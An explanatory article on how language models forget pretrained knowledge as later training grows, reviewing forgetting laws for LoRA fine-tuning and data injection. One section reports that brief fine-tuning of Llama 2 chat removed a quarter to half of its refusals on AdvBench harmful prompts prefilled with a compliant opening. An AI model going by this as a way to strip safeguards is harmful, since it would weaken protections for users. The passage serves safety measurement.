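# How forgetting of pretrained knowledge and behavior scales with the amount of later training

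## The question of an overwriting ratio, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Pretraining, which comes first and usually uses the most data, teaches the network to predict a broad corpus of web pages, books and computer code. Later training shapes the result into, for example, an assistant that answers questions or an agent that writes software. Both stages adjust the same parameters, the numbers (often billions) that store what the network has learned, so later training can damage what the network learned in pretraining. Researchers call a measured loss of this kind forgetting.

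More later training should cause more forgetting. A stronger idea is that pretrained behavior disappears once the ratio of later to earlier training reaches some fixed value, an overwriting ratio. If such a ratio exists, anyone who knows the sizes of a model's training stages can tell how much of its pretrained behavior remains.

### How training works

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The pretraining loss is the average loss over text that resembles the pretraining corpus but that the model never trained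 on. Perplexity is e raised to this average. A loss of 2.30 nats is a perplexity of about 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.1 nats raises perplexity by about a tenth, from 7.4 to 8.2.

Training lowers the loss through a long series of small corrections. For each one the software takes a batch of sequences, computes the loss on them and works out the gradient, which shows how each parameter would have to move for the loss to fall. It then applies a simple rule:

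new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

One such correction is called a step, or update. Common optimizers rescale the gradient first, so the learning rate roughly sets how far each parameter moves. The rule does not protect older knowledge, because the gradient reflects only the current batch. A step that worsens predictions on some other kind of text is not penalized unless that text is in the batch.

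Later training can be continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining is more next-token prediction on a large new corpus. Fine-tuning uses a smaller and narrower dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Reinforcement learning of language models is mostly on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just produced, which is necessarily close to what it would already write.

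### Turning steps into a ratio

The training ratio is the number of tokens in later training divided by the number in pretraining. Training recipes often list steps instead, and the conversion takes one multiplication. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text for 95,368 steps, each on 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens:

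95,368 × 512 × 4,096 ≈ 200 billion tokens

Fine-tuning then used about 0.46 billion tokens after 200 billion of pretraining, a ratio of 0.0023, or one fine-tuning token for roughly every 435 pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning was also started from earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through pretraining. For a checkpoint with only 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the same 0.46 billion tokens of fine-tuning give a ratio of 0.046, which is twenty times larger.

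For released models, the ratio of later training to pretraining depends on where one draws the line between the two. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts for two open models. Olmo 3 7B went through 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of "mid-training" (continued pretraining on selected text) and 45 billion after that. For SmolLM3 the counts are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. Mid-training is further next-token training on a new corpus, so it belongs with later training, and the ratios are 0.033 for Olmo 3 7B and 0.40 for SmolLM3. Counting it as pretraining instead gives 0.007 and 0.003, which for SmolLM3 is more than a hundredfold lower.

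A token count also leaves out how hard each token pushes on the parameters. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for a run that took OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, through its later stages:

| Stage | Batch | Length | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens | 23,852 updates | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 128 sequences | 13,466 updates | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
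| Tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 128 pairs | 2,905 updates | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 48 prompts, 16 responses to each | 2,604 steps of 2 updates | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The learning rate is about 150 times lower in reinforcement learning than in mid-training. The sum of the learning rates over all updates is a crude measure of how far the parameters could move. This sum is about 0.89 for mid-training, where the rate declines linearly to zero, and 0.0026 for reinforcement learning, where the rate is constant, so the two differ by a factor of about 340. The gap in tokens is much smaller. Reinforcement learning produced about 2 million responses, or 2 billion tokens assuming 1,000 tokens per response, which is one twenty-fifth of the 50 billion tokens in mid-training. Two stages with equal token counts may therefore overwrite old knowledge to very different degrees.

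Replay also complicates the count. It mixes old data, or data resembling it, into later training to reduce forgetting, but the replayed tokens still raise the training ratio.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Pretraining loss shows whether a model has become worse at predicting its old kind of text. KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) shows how far its output probabilities have moved, for better or worse. With P for the probabilities before later training and Q for those after it,

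KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens x. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Suppose the pretrained model assigns 0.5 to each of two tokens, and the further trained model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 nats. With P and Q exchanged it is 0.37, so it matters which direction a study reports. Developers also use KL divergence as a brake during training: they subtract a multiple of it from the reward, and the model then pays for drifting from a reference copy. The multiple in the OLMo 2 run was 0.01.

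### Early work on forgetting

One of the first clear descriptions of forgetting in neural networks came in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one, and then on the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the second training, to 1% after five more, and to 0% by the fifteenth. People forget gradually in comparable memory experiments, so the network's abrupt forgetting came to be called "catastrophic". The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still credits McCloskey and Cohen and applies the term to modern deep networks.

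Researchers qualified the result over the following decade. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who found that networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered the old material very quickly when retrained, though later work also found deeper losses. McRae and Hetherington pretrained networks on random samples from a domain with a regular structure, and catastrophic interference in later learning disappeared. French attributes this to the network having already captured the regularities, so that new examples looked much like old ones. O'Reilly and McClelland add that a faster learning rate causes more interference. These networks were tiny, so their forgetting curves can't be used to make numerical predictions about a model with billions of parameters.

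### Why people ask about the ratio

Language models pick up humanlike tendencies from human writing. An assistant may refer to "our ancestors" when explaining sugar cravings, or express frustration at a hard task. There is disagreement about what happens to these tendencies as developers increase the amount of reinforcement learning relative to pretraining.

Some researchers think pretrained behaviors persist through later training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect a massive expansion of later training to make models less like their pretrained versions, but they had not found their account less useful during 2025, when later training expanded rapidly. The small-scale experiments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*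 (2026) support the related view that later training controls which persona appears but cannot install values the model did not learn in pretraining.

Others hold that enough reinforcement learning erases the tendencies. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of human likeness after later training in general. The LessWrong post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* allows that weak reinforcement learning may only select among learned characters, but argues that strong reinforcement learning drives a model toward whatever earns reward, humanlike or not. It asks, "Where does that transition occur, and how could we measure it?" A comment on the forum's copy of *The persona selection model* offers a rough answer by citing the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training for agency starts to distort the assistant's character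 "as it comes to eclipse the amount of compute spent on pretraining".

That answer puts the turning point near equal amounts of pretraining and later training, measured in compute. In reinforcement learning, a ratio measured in compute differs from one measured in tokens, because the model also uses compute to generate the responses it trains on.

### What would count as an overwriting ratio

To speak of a point of loss one needs a scale. Let B₀ be the pretrained model's score on some behavior, B(r) its score after later training at ratio r, and F the score of a model without the benefit of pretraining. The share lost is then

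L(r) = (B₀ − B(r)) / (B₀ − F)

For fine-tuning, a researcher can measure F by giving a randomly initialized model the same later training. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning. As Shen and colleagues note, a randomly initialized model almost never earns a reward at the start, so it has hardly anything to learn from, and chance performance has to be used as F.

People could mean any of the following by an overwriting ratio:

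- a half-loss point, the ratio at which L reaches 0.5;
- a point of total loss, where L reaches 1 and the pretrained behavior is no more common than it would have been without pretraining;
- a stable point, which is either of these if it also stays put when the model's size, the learning rate and the data change.

The weaker senses are easy to satisfy because almost any behavior that declines steadily under later training has a half-loss point. But that point may be 0.01 for one model and 10 for another. Only if it were stable could we use the relative size of two training stages to infer how much of the model's character is left.

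To find an overwriting ratio, a study has to vary both budgets independently. Suppose a model with 10 billion tokens of pretraining loses half of some behavior after 1 billion tokens of later training. The loss may depend on the ratio of 0.1 or only on the billion tokens. A run with 100 billion tokens of pretraining and 10 billion afterwards would separate the two, because that model should also lose half if the ratio determines the loss. Shen and colleagues show that such a design is feasible at small scale. They trained models on chess games, with moves in place of words, and covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. However, they mainly measured skill gained at chess puzzles. Their closest result to forgetting is that, in the larger models, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts stayed almost flat under reinforcement learning and in some cases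 fell slightly.

The study also needs a wide range of ratios. Experiments around 0.01 give little evidence about a change that supposedly happens near 1, and a curve that is flat up to 0.1 may still fall steeply afterwards. To establish a ratio in the stable sense, the study must repeat the whole sweep with other model sizes, learning rates and datasets, which takes a lot of compute. A single-model study cannot meet this condition.

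Finally, the measure has to be behavioral, meaning how often the model does the thing in question. Pretraining loss averages over every kind of text, so it can barely change when a model loses one tendency, and KL divergence shows that something changed but not what. Even a behavioral test can mislead if it covers a single setting. When Marks and colleagues gave the assistant Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a purely pretrained model might. A test inside the chat format would have recorded that behavior as lost. This may be suppression, where a model stops showing a behavior, rather than erasure, where the internal representations that support it are gone. The relearning test that Hetherington and Seidenberg used on their small networks helps tell the two apart, because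 suppressed behavior should come back after far less training than it took to learn.

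## A first fitted law: LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B

A forgetting law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts forgetting from quantities such as the number of training steps. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) probably contains the first one for large language models. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned copies of the assistant model Llama 2 7B chat and measured how far each drifted from the original. Meta released that model in July 2023, so the numbers are dated. The study's most striking claim is that stopping fine-tuning early does not prevent forgetting, which can now be checked against newer experiments.

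### LoRA and its rank

Kalajdzievski wanted to vary the number of parameters that fine-tuning changes. Comparing small models with large ones would have muddled the result, because they also differ in their pretraining. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this problem by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on, called an adapter, beside them.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices that turn an input vector x into an output vector. With LoRA the calculation becomes

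output = (W + γBA)x + b

where W and b are the frozen parameters, A and B are two trainable matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. A has r rows and B has r columns, and r is the rank. The product BA can change the output in at most r independent directions, so a low rank limits the kind of change as well as the size of the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million parameters. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B usually starts at zero, as Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, so the model's output is unchanged when fine-tuning begins.

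Kalajdzievski used six ranks, doubling from 8 to 256. These adapters have about 20 million to 640 million parameters in total, against 6.5 billion for full fine-tuning, which changes nearly everything. (The paper's appendix gives the 640 million figure for rank 8, but its own count for rank 2,500 shows that it belongs to rank 256.)

### Twelve short runs

Each rank was paired with two datasets. OpenOrca consists of instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it stood for learning new skills. The second dataset, News, came from 100 web articles of September 2023, which Llama 2 could not have seen, and stood for learning new facts. Every run lasted 260 steps, with 32 sequences per step and at most 512 tokens per sequence:

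260 × 32 × 512 ≈ 4.3 million tokens

This is an upper limit, since some examples may have been shorter than 512 tokens. It is probably far too high for News, because filling 260 steps without repetition would require each of the 100 articles to be about 42,600 tokens long, the length of a short book.

Meta reported pretraining Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the training ratio was at most 0.000002, or one fine-tuning token for every 470,000 pretraining tokens. That is about a thousand times lower than in the fine-tuning runs of Shen and colleagues. All twelve runs started from the same model, so we can't tell from the results whether the ratio matters.

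The starting model also makes the forgetting harder to interpret, because Llama 2 chat had already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and what it forgot could have been learned in those stages rather than in pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), a later study of the same question, lists this starting point among its main differences from Kalajdzievski's work.

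### Scoring a model against its former self

To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the test portion of WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia text. At each position the original model predicts a next token, ŷ. Forgetting is the fine-tuned model's average loss on those predictions:

forgetting = average of −ln Q(ŷ)

where Q is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to ŷ. The token that really came next in the text plays no part. Suppose the original model gave its favorite token a probability of 0.6 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.4. The measure then goes from 0.51 to 0.92 nats. It does not start at zero, because the original model is never fully certain of its own predictions. The measure is a close relative of KL divergence.

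Models are scored this way because accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on 6,400 OpenOrca examples and tested it on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of the questions.

Kalajdzievski interprets this to mean that the two models succeed and fail on different questions, which goes a little too far because switching from one wrong answer to another also lowers agreement. The three percentages are compatible with anything from 2.1% to about 17.5% of the questions going from right to wrong, and only those changes are losses in the ordinary sense. The forgetting measure has the same weakness, since it also counts correcting an old mistake as forgetting.

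### The two formulas

The first result is a straight line. Across all ranks and all steps after the first 50, which Kalajdzievski dropped as a warm-up period, forgetting rose in proportion as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell:

forgetting = s − c × fine-tuning loss

Every 0.1 nats of improvement on the new data came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting on OpenOrca and about 0.11 nats on News. The fitted line accounts for roughly 95% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97% for News, and the adapter's rank made little difference to where a run fell on it.

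The second formula predicts forgetting before anyone has trained the model. It borrows its shape from pretraining, where loss falls as a power of model size and of training tokens, down to a floor that further training can't remove. Kalajdzievski found that the fine-tuning loss follows the same kind of curve very closely (R² above 0.995). As forgetting is nearly a linear function of that loss, it should follow such a curve too:

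forgetting = K − k × [ (a/P)^α + (b/N)^β ]^ρ

P is the number of parameters being tuned and N is the number of steps. This is called a shifted power law because of the constant K.

| Constant | OpenOrca | News |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the line, c | 1.73 | 1.06 |
| Intercept of the line, s | 2.05 | 3.13 |
| R² of the line | 0.945 | 0.974 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Exponent for steps, β | 0.147 | 0.104 |
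| Outer exponent, ρ | 7.69 | 7.60 |
| a (parameters) | 388,000 | 11,000 |
| b (steps) | 23.6 | 97.8 |
| k (nats) | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |
| K (nats) | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| R² of the power law | 0.960 | 0.977 |

The inner exponents are small, but the outer one magnifies their effect. For OpenOrca at rank 8, the formula gives 0.71 nats of forgetting at step 50 and 0.87 at step 260. Raising the rank to 256, which tunes 32 times as many parameters, increases forgetting at step 260 only to 0.92. Within this range, five times as many steps increase forgetting more than 32 times as many parameters. The formula can never exceed K, which matters when applying it to much longer training.

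The line fit poorly outside the conditions it was fitted to. Kalajdzievski also ran other kinds of fine-tuning on OpenOrca, including full fine-tuning, LoRA at ranks of 1,000 and 2,500, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which tunes only 1.1 million parameters. On these runs the line's R² dropped to 0.185, mainly because it underestimated forgetting for IA3 and for the top three layers. The power law fit better, with an R² of 0.871. Models fine-tuned to the same loss by different methods can therefore forget different amounts. These results, in the study's appendix, are the first evidence against treating the line as a general rule.

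### Lost refusals

Kalajdzievski also tested behavior, using the rank-8 models, which had forgotten least. Each model received 50 harmful requests drawn at random from the AdvBench benchmark. The printed examples suggest that each prompt already contained the opening of a compliant answer ("Sure, here is..."), which makes refusing harder. The original model refused 32 of the 50 requests, the model fine-tuned on News refused 24, and the model fine-tuned on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused anything the original had accepted, so fine-tuning on News removed a quarter of the original refusals and fine-tuning on OpenOrca removed half.

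The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss of refusals runs from about 11% to 43% for the News model and from 32% to 68% for the OpenOrca model. Even the low ends are large for at most 4.3 million tokens of training on material that was not chosen to remove refusals. Training on OpenOrca brought refusals to the half-loss point described in the previous section at a training ratio of about two in a million. But Llama 2 chat learned to refuse largely in the training that followed its pretraining, so a ratio to pretraining tokens is the wrong measure for this behavior.

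The refusal counts also don't match the forgetting measure. Kalajdzievski's constants give the rank-8 News model 0.97 nats of forgetting on encyclopedia text after 260 steps and the OpenOrca model 0.87, yet the News model kept more of its refusals. Training on News also reduced ARC performance more. The paper sensibly explains that OpenOrca trains a model to follow instructions, which carries over to harmful ones, and contains a good deal of reasoning, which helps preserve ARC performance.

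### Does stopping early help?

If every run falls on the same line, stopping at step 100 instead of step 260 reduces forgetting only by giving up a proportionate amount of learning, and changing the rank doesn't improve this tradeoff. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor changing the number of parameters tuned avoids forgetting in conventional fine-tuning.

The part about early stopping has held up fairly well. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in full, without LoRA, and found that severe forgetting sets in early in training. They conclude that fewer passes through the data would not prevent it. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, similarly found that the internal representations of 1-billion-parameter models moved away from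 those of the pretrained model fastest during the first steps.

Later results don't fit a single line. Kalajdzievski's description of the training setup gives the optimizer, batch size and context length but no learning rate, and nothing suggests that the learning rate varied between runs. Rofin and colleagues did vary it. Among copies of a model trained to the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, comparing two training settings. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches ended 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a suite of older abilities, so no line with a fixed slope can describe both runs.

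Neither of those experiments used LoRA. The best-known LoRA result is from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B and reported the result in its title. The paper presented rank as a way to trade learning against forgetting, much as Kalajdzievski's line would suggest, but it used only one learning rate for each setup. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried a range of learning rates on the same model, saved checkpoints along the way and kept the best combinations of learning and retention. Full fine-tuning then learned more and forgot less than LoRA, provided it used the same optimizer as pretraining. On the much smaller GPT-2, higher ranks also gave better combinations than lower ones, whereas Kalajdzievski had found that rank hardly mattered.

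LoRA's record in other recent comparisons is mixed. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the older language model BERT learned several tasks in a row. Forgetting of earlier tasks averaged 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning, but final accuracy was also lower with LoRA, 59.5% against 64.5%. In one case from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model with a rank-8 adapter scored well below its fully fine-tuned counterpart on two coding benchmarks after nine passes through the data.

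Some methods reduce forgetting with almost no loss in learning, which is impossible for conventional fine-tuning according to Kalajdzievski's line. Sliwa and colleagues first estimate which adapter parameters matter most to the model's older abilities, then penalize changes to them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems with rank-16 adapters. After plain LoRA, the model scored 60.9% on three commonsense and science tests and 24.8% on the new problems. With the penalty, it scored 64.9% and 24.0%. The drop on the new problems is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, while the gain on the older tests is several times larger than that variation.

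Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, reduced forgetting more by changing one optimizer setting than by using LoRA. They trained a model of 0.5 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on English and code. Compared with full fine-tuning, a rank-16 LoRA adapter reduced forgetting by 12.0% but also reduced learning by 27.1%. Full fine-tuning with a setting that damps very small updates in the output layer reduced forgetting by 69.5% without reducing learning. Training the output layer alongside the adapter at the same learning rate raised forgetting from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. The damping setting removed 91% of that forgetting, and the model learned more Korean than with any of the other adapter setups.

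## A law in model size and data: 1,500 fine-tuning runs

Kalajdzievski's twelve runs all started from one model, so they could not show whether a larger model forgets less. Louis Bethune and five colleagues at Apple varied model size in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models, fine-tuned them in 1,500 runs and fitted a formula for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. The formula contains both the size of the model and the amount of fine-tuning data, but the design of the experiment doesn't allow a training ratio to be derived from it.

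### Five models, twelve kinds of text

The models share GPT-2's architecture. Bethune and colleagues pretrained each one on web text, aiming for 100 tokens per parameter. The actual ratio ranged from 79 to 124.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Pretraining learning rate | 30 million tokens as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 41 million | 5.1 billion | 124 | 0.001 | 0.59% |
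| Small | 109 million | 12 billion | 110 | 0.001 | 0.25% |
| Medium | 334 million | 33 billion | 99 | 0.001 | 0.09% |
| Large | 665 million | 66 billion | 99 | 0.0003 | 0.05% |
| XL | 1.27 billion | 100 billion | 79 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

They fine-tuned on twelve domains from the Pile, a public text collection that includes arXiv papers, GitHub code, Wikipedia articles and emails from the energy company Enron. They cut each domain down to 300,000, 900,000, 3 million, 9 million or 30 million tokens to imitate a developer with little data. They also mixed in fresh pretraining text, a form of replay they call injection, which made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the examples. Five models, five dataset sizes, five injection levels and twelve domains give the 1,500 runs. Every run updated all the parameters and lasted 12,000 steps.

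A model that goes through a small dataset many times begins to memorize it. Its loss on the training examples falls toward zero, while its loss on unseen text from the same domain falls and then rises. Bethune and colleagues took their measurements when the loss on unseen text was lowest, which is where a careful developer would stop training. Without injection of pretraining data, the pretraining loss rises throughout fine-tuning.

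The stopping rule therefore greatly affects the numbers. For the tiny model fine-tuned on 3 million tokens of GitHub code without injection, the fitted law gives a rise of about 0.3 nats at the best checkpoint, from a starting loss of roughly 3.2. The plot of the full 12,000 steps needs a loss axis that extends to 6.0. So the law describes how much a model has forgotten when it has learned the new domain as well as it can, and it provides little information about a run that continues past that point.

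### The formula, term by term

The law for the pretraining loss is

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning dataset, N is the number of parameters (in Kalajdzievski's formula, N is the number of steps), and p is the injected fraction, so 1% means p = 0.01. Bethune and colleagues fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each domain.

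D is in the numerator because a larger dataset takes longer to overfit, so the best checkpoint comes later, when the model has drifted further from where it started. N is in the denominator because larger models forgot less. Bethune and colleagues suspect that a large model has enough capacity to learn the new material without losing the old, though they did not test capacity separately from size.

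In the formula, injecting pretraining text multiplies the model size N. With B = 544, the value in the arXiv version, injecting 1% pretraining text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger would. The paper interprets this multiplier as a share of the parameters being reserved for the old task, but the multiplier was fitted to the results, and nobody looked inside the models for such a division.

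E is about 0.05 or 0.06 nats in every domain and doesn't shrink with a smaller dataset or a larger model. Bethune and colleagues trace it to the learning rate, which fell to one-hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining but was held at one-thirtieth of that peak during fine-tuning. They point out that even further training on pretraining text alone at this higher rate undoes some of the benefit of ending pretraining at a low rate. Part of the measured forgetting would therefore occur even without a new domain.

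| Domain | β (data) | α (size) | A | B | Forgetting with 10 times the data | Forgetting with 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1,523 | 544 | × 2.0 | ÷ 5.5 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.74 | 389 | 9,135 | × 2.8 | ÷ 5.5 |
| Wikipedia | 0.10 | 0.53 | 239 | 287 | × 1.3 | ÷ 3.4 |
| GitHub | 0.33 | 0.61 | 85 | 1,512 | × 2.1 | ÷ 4.1 |

The last two columns apply only to the middle term, because E doesn't change. They follow from the exponents. Ten times as many arXiv tokens multiply the term by 10^0.30, or 2.0, and ten times as many parameters divide it by 10^0.74, or 5.5. The values of A can't be compared across rows, because each one compensates for the exponents in its row. GitHub, for example, has the smallest A of the four but still causes more forgetting than Wikipedia in a small model.

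### A worked example

One example just inside the fitted range is the largest model, fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of arXiv papers with no injection.

30,000,000^0.30 ≈ 175

1,270,000,000^0.74 ≈ 5.46 million

1,523 × 175 / 5.46 million ≈ 0.05

Adding E = 0.06 brings the total rise to 0.11 nats, which increases perplexity by about 12%. For the tiny model, 41,000,000^0.74 is only about 430,000, so the middle term is 0.62 and the total rise is 0.68 nats, which nearly doubles perplexity. With 1% injection, the largest model's rise drops to 0.07 nats, of which E accounts for 0.06.

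The same calculation for the other domains, again with 30 million tokens, gives these predicted rises in nats:

| Domain | 41 million parameters | Same, with 1% injection | 1.27 billion parameters | Same, with 1% injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DM Mathematics | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GitHub | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

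These figures assume that N and D are raw counts, which the paper's plots support. Adding the predicted rises to the tiny model's starting loss of about 3.2 nats gives 3.9 for arXiv, 3.8 for GitHub, 5.0 for DM Mathematics and 3.4 for Wikipedia. The highest axis labels in the corresponding plots are 3.8, 3.8, 5.0 and 3.2. If both were in millions, the predicted rise for the tiny model on arXiv would be about 270 nats, which is absurd.

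Across domains, the predicted loss differs from the measured loss by 0.49% on average. Bethune and colleagues also refitted the law using only the three smaller models and at most 3 million tokens, then predicted the loss of the two larger models at 9 and 30 million tokens. The average error was 0.83%, so the formula stayed accurate when extrapolated tenfold in data and fourfold in model size. They did not test anything close to the token counts of a large reinforcement-learning run.

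However, those percentages refer to the whole loss, most of which existed before fine-tuning. An error of 0.83% on a loss of 2.5 nats is 0.02 nats, which is negligible beside the tiny model's rise of 0.68 but about a fifth of the largest model's rise of 0.11. The paper also prints the exponents to two decimals, and because N and D are so large, the rounding alone could shift the middle term by up to a fifth.

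A rise of 0.68 nats can be large or small depending on the scale. Bethune and colleagues estimate that on arXiv their smaller models lose up to 80% of the progress made in pretraining. But a model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.4 nats, and a rise of 0.68 from 3.2 is only about a tenth of the way there. Both figures can hold because the loss drops steeply at the start of pretraining and very slowly later, so a modest rise can cancel most of the training effort while the model still predicts text far better than chance. An overwriting ratio would therefore be very different if it were measured in training effort rather than in loss.

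### Why the law has no training ratio

In the table of models, the larger models were also pretrained on more tokens. The largest has 31 times as many parameters as the smallest and was pretrained on 20 times as many tokens. When it forgets less, the cause could be its size, its longer pretraining or both, and curve fitting can't separate these effects. Bethune and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because developers usually train one model per size and pretraining a whole grid of models would have been too expensive.

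The algebra makes the problem plain. Write T for pretraining tokens and set T = 100 × N. The middle term of the law, leaving out injection, can then take any of these forms:

- A × D^β / N^α, in which only the model's size protects it;
- A × 100^α × D^β / T^α, in which only the length of pretraining does;
- A × 100^β × (D/T)^β / N^(α−β), in which forgetting depends on the training ratio D/T and on size.

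All three forms give the same predictions for models pretrained on 100 tokens per parameter, but different ones for a model of the same size pretrained on 10. For arXiv, the middle term stays the same under the first form, becomes 5.5 times larger under the second and doubles under the third. A grid that varied both budgets, like the one Shen and colleagues used for chess, could show which form fits best.

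Even so, forgetting seems unlikely to depend on the training ratio alone. If it did, N would drop out of the third form, which requires α and β to be equal, but α is larger in all twelve domains. For example, the law predicts a rise of 0.28 nats for the tiny model with 900,000 arXiv tokens, a ratio of 0.018%, and 0.11 nats for the largest model with 30 million, a ratio of 0.030%. The predicted forgetting is therefore lower for the model with the higher ratio.

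The law has no term for the fine-tuning learning rate, which differed between the smaller and larger models. The paper lists a pretraining learning rate of 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones, and each model was fine-tuned at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate. The larger models were therefore fine-tuned at less than a third of the smaller models' rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a lower fine-tuning rate reduces forgetting in much smaller models, so some of the protection that the law attributes to size through α may come from the lower rate. Bethune and colleagues varied the fine-tuning rate from 1/300 of the peak to the full peak, but only for the largest model on arXiv data, and chose 1/30 to balance learning and stability.

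The effect of domain is harder to explain, because an overwriting ratio that ignores what the later training contains can't account for it. At 30 million tokens the tiny model's training ratio is 0.59% in every domain, yet the predicted rise runs from 0.17 nats on Wikipedia to 1.82 on DM Mathematics, a set of program-generated arithmetic and algebra questions. Size, pretraining and learning rate are identical, so this tenfold difference comes from the data. Wikipedia resembles the web text used in pretraining, and the generated questions don't.

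### Unique tokens and processed tokens

The shares in the table of models count each fine-tuning token once. At 30 million tokens, they range from 0.03% for the largest model to about 0.6% for the tiny one, and with the smallest dataset they fall as low as 0.0003%. But the models trained on the same tokens many times, and every pass updated the parameters.

Bethune and colleagues describe one run that reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 steps. Each step used 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

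1,800 × 32 × 1,024 ≈ 59 million tokens processed

This model would have gone through the 300,000-token dataset almost 200 times. At the same batch size, the full 12,000 steps process 393 million tokens, or 7.7% of the tiny model's pretraining. That is the highest share any of the five models could have reached, assuming fine-tuning used the same batch sizes as pretraining. The ratios measured in processed tokens are much higher than those in the table, but still far below 1.

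In the law, D is the number of unique tokens, because in these experiments that number determines how long the model can usefully train. Using processed tokens instead would inflate the prediction for any small dataset repeated many times in training.

### One percent of the old data

The study's most cited result is about injection. According to the abstract, mixing in "as little as 1%" of pretraining data prevents the model from forgetting, and the peer-reviewed version of July 2025 repeats the claim.

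Injection changes what each update aims at. The model minimizes

(1 − p) × loss on new data + p × loss on pretraining data

so an update that damages predictions on old text now carries a small penalty. In the 1,800-step run, 1% amounts to about 600,000 pretraining tokens, against at least 5.1 billion in the original pretraining. Such a small dose can work because the model doesn't have to learn the old material again. It only has to avoid drifting away from it. The dose does need variety, though. When Bethune and colleagues restricted the supply to as few as 32,000 distinct pretraining tokens, long runs repeated them so often that the model overfitted to those too, and its pretraining loss went up.

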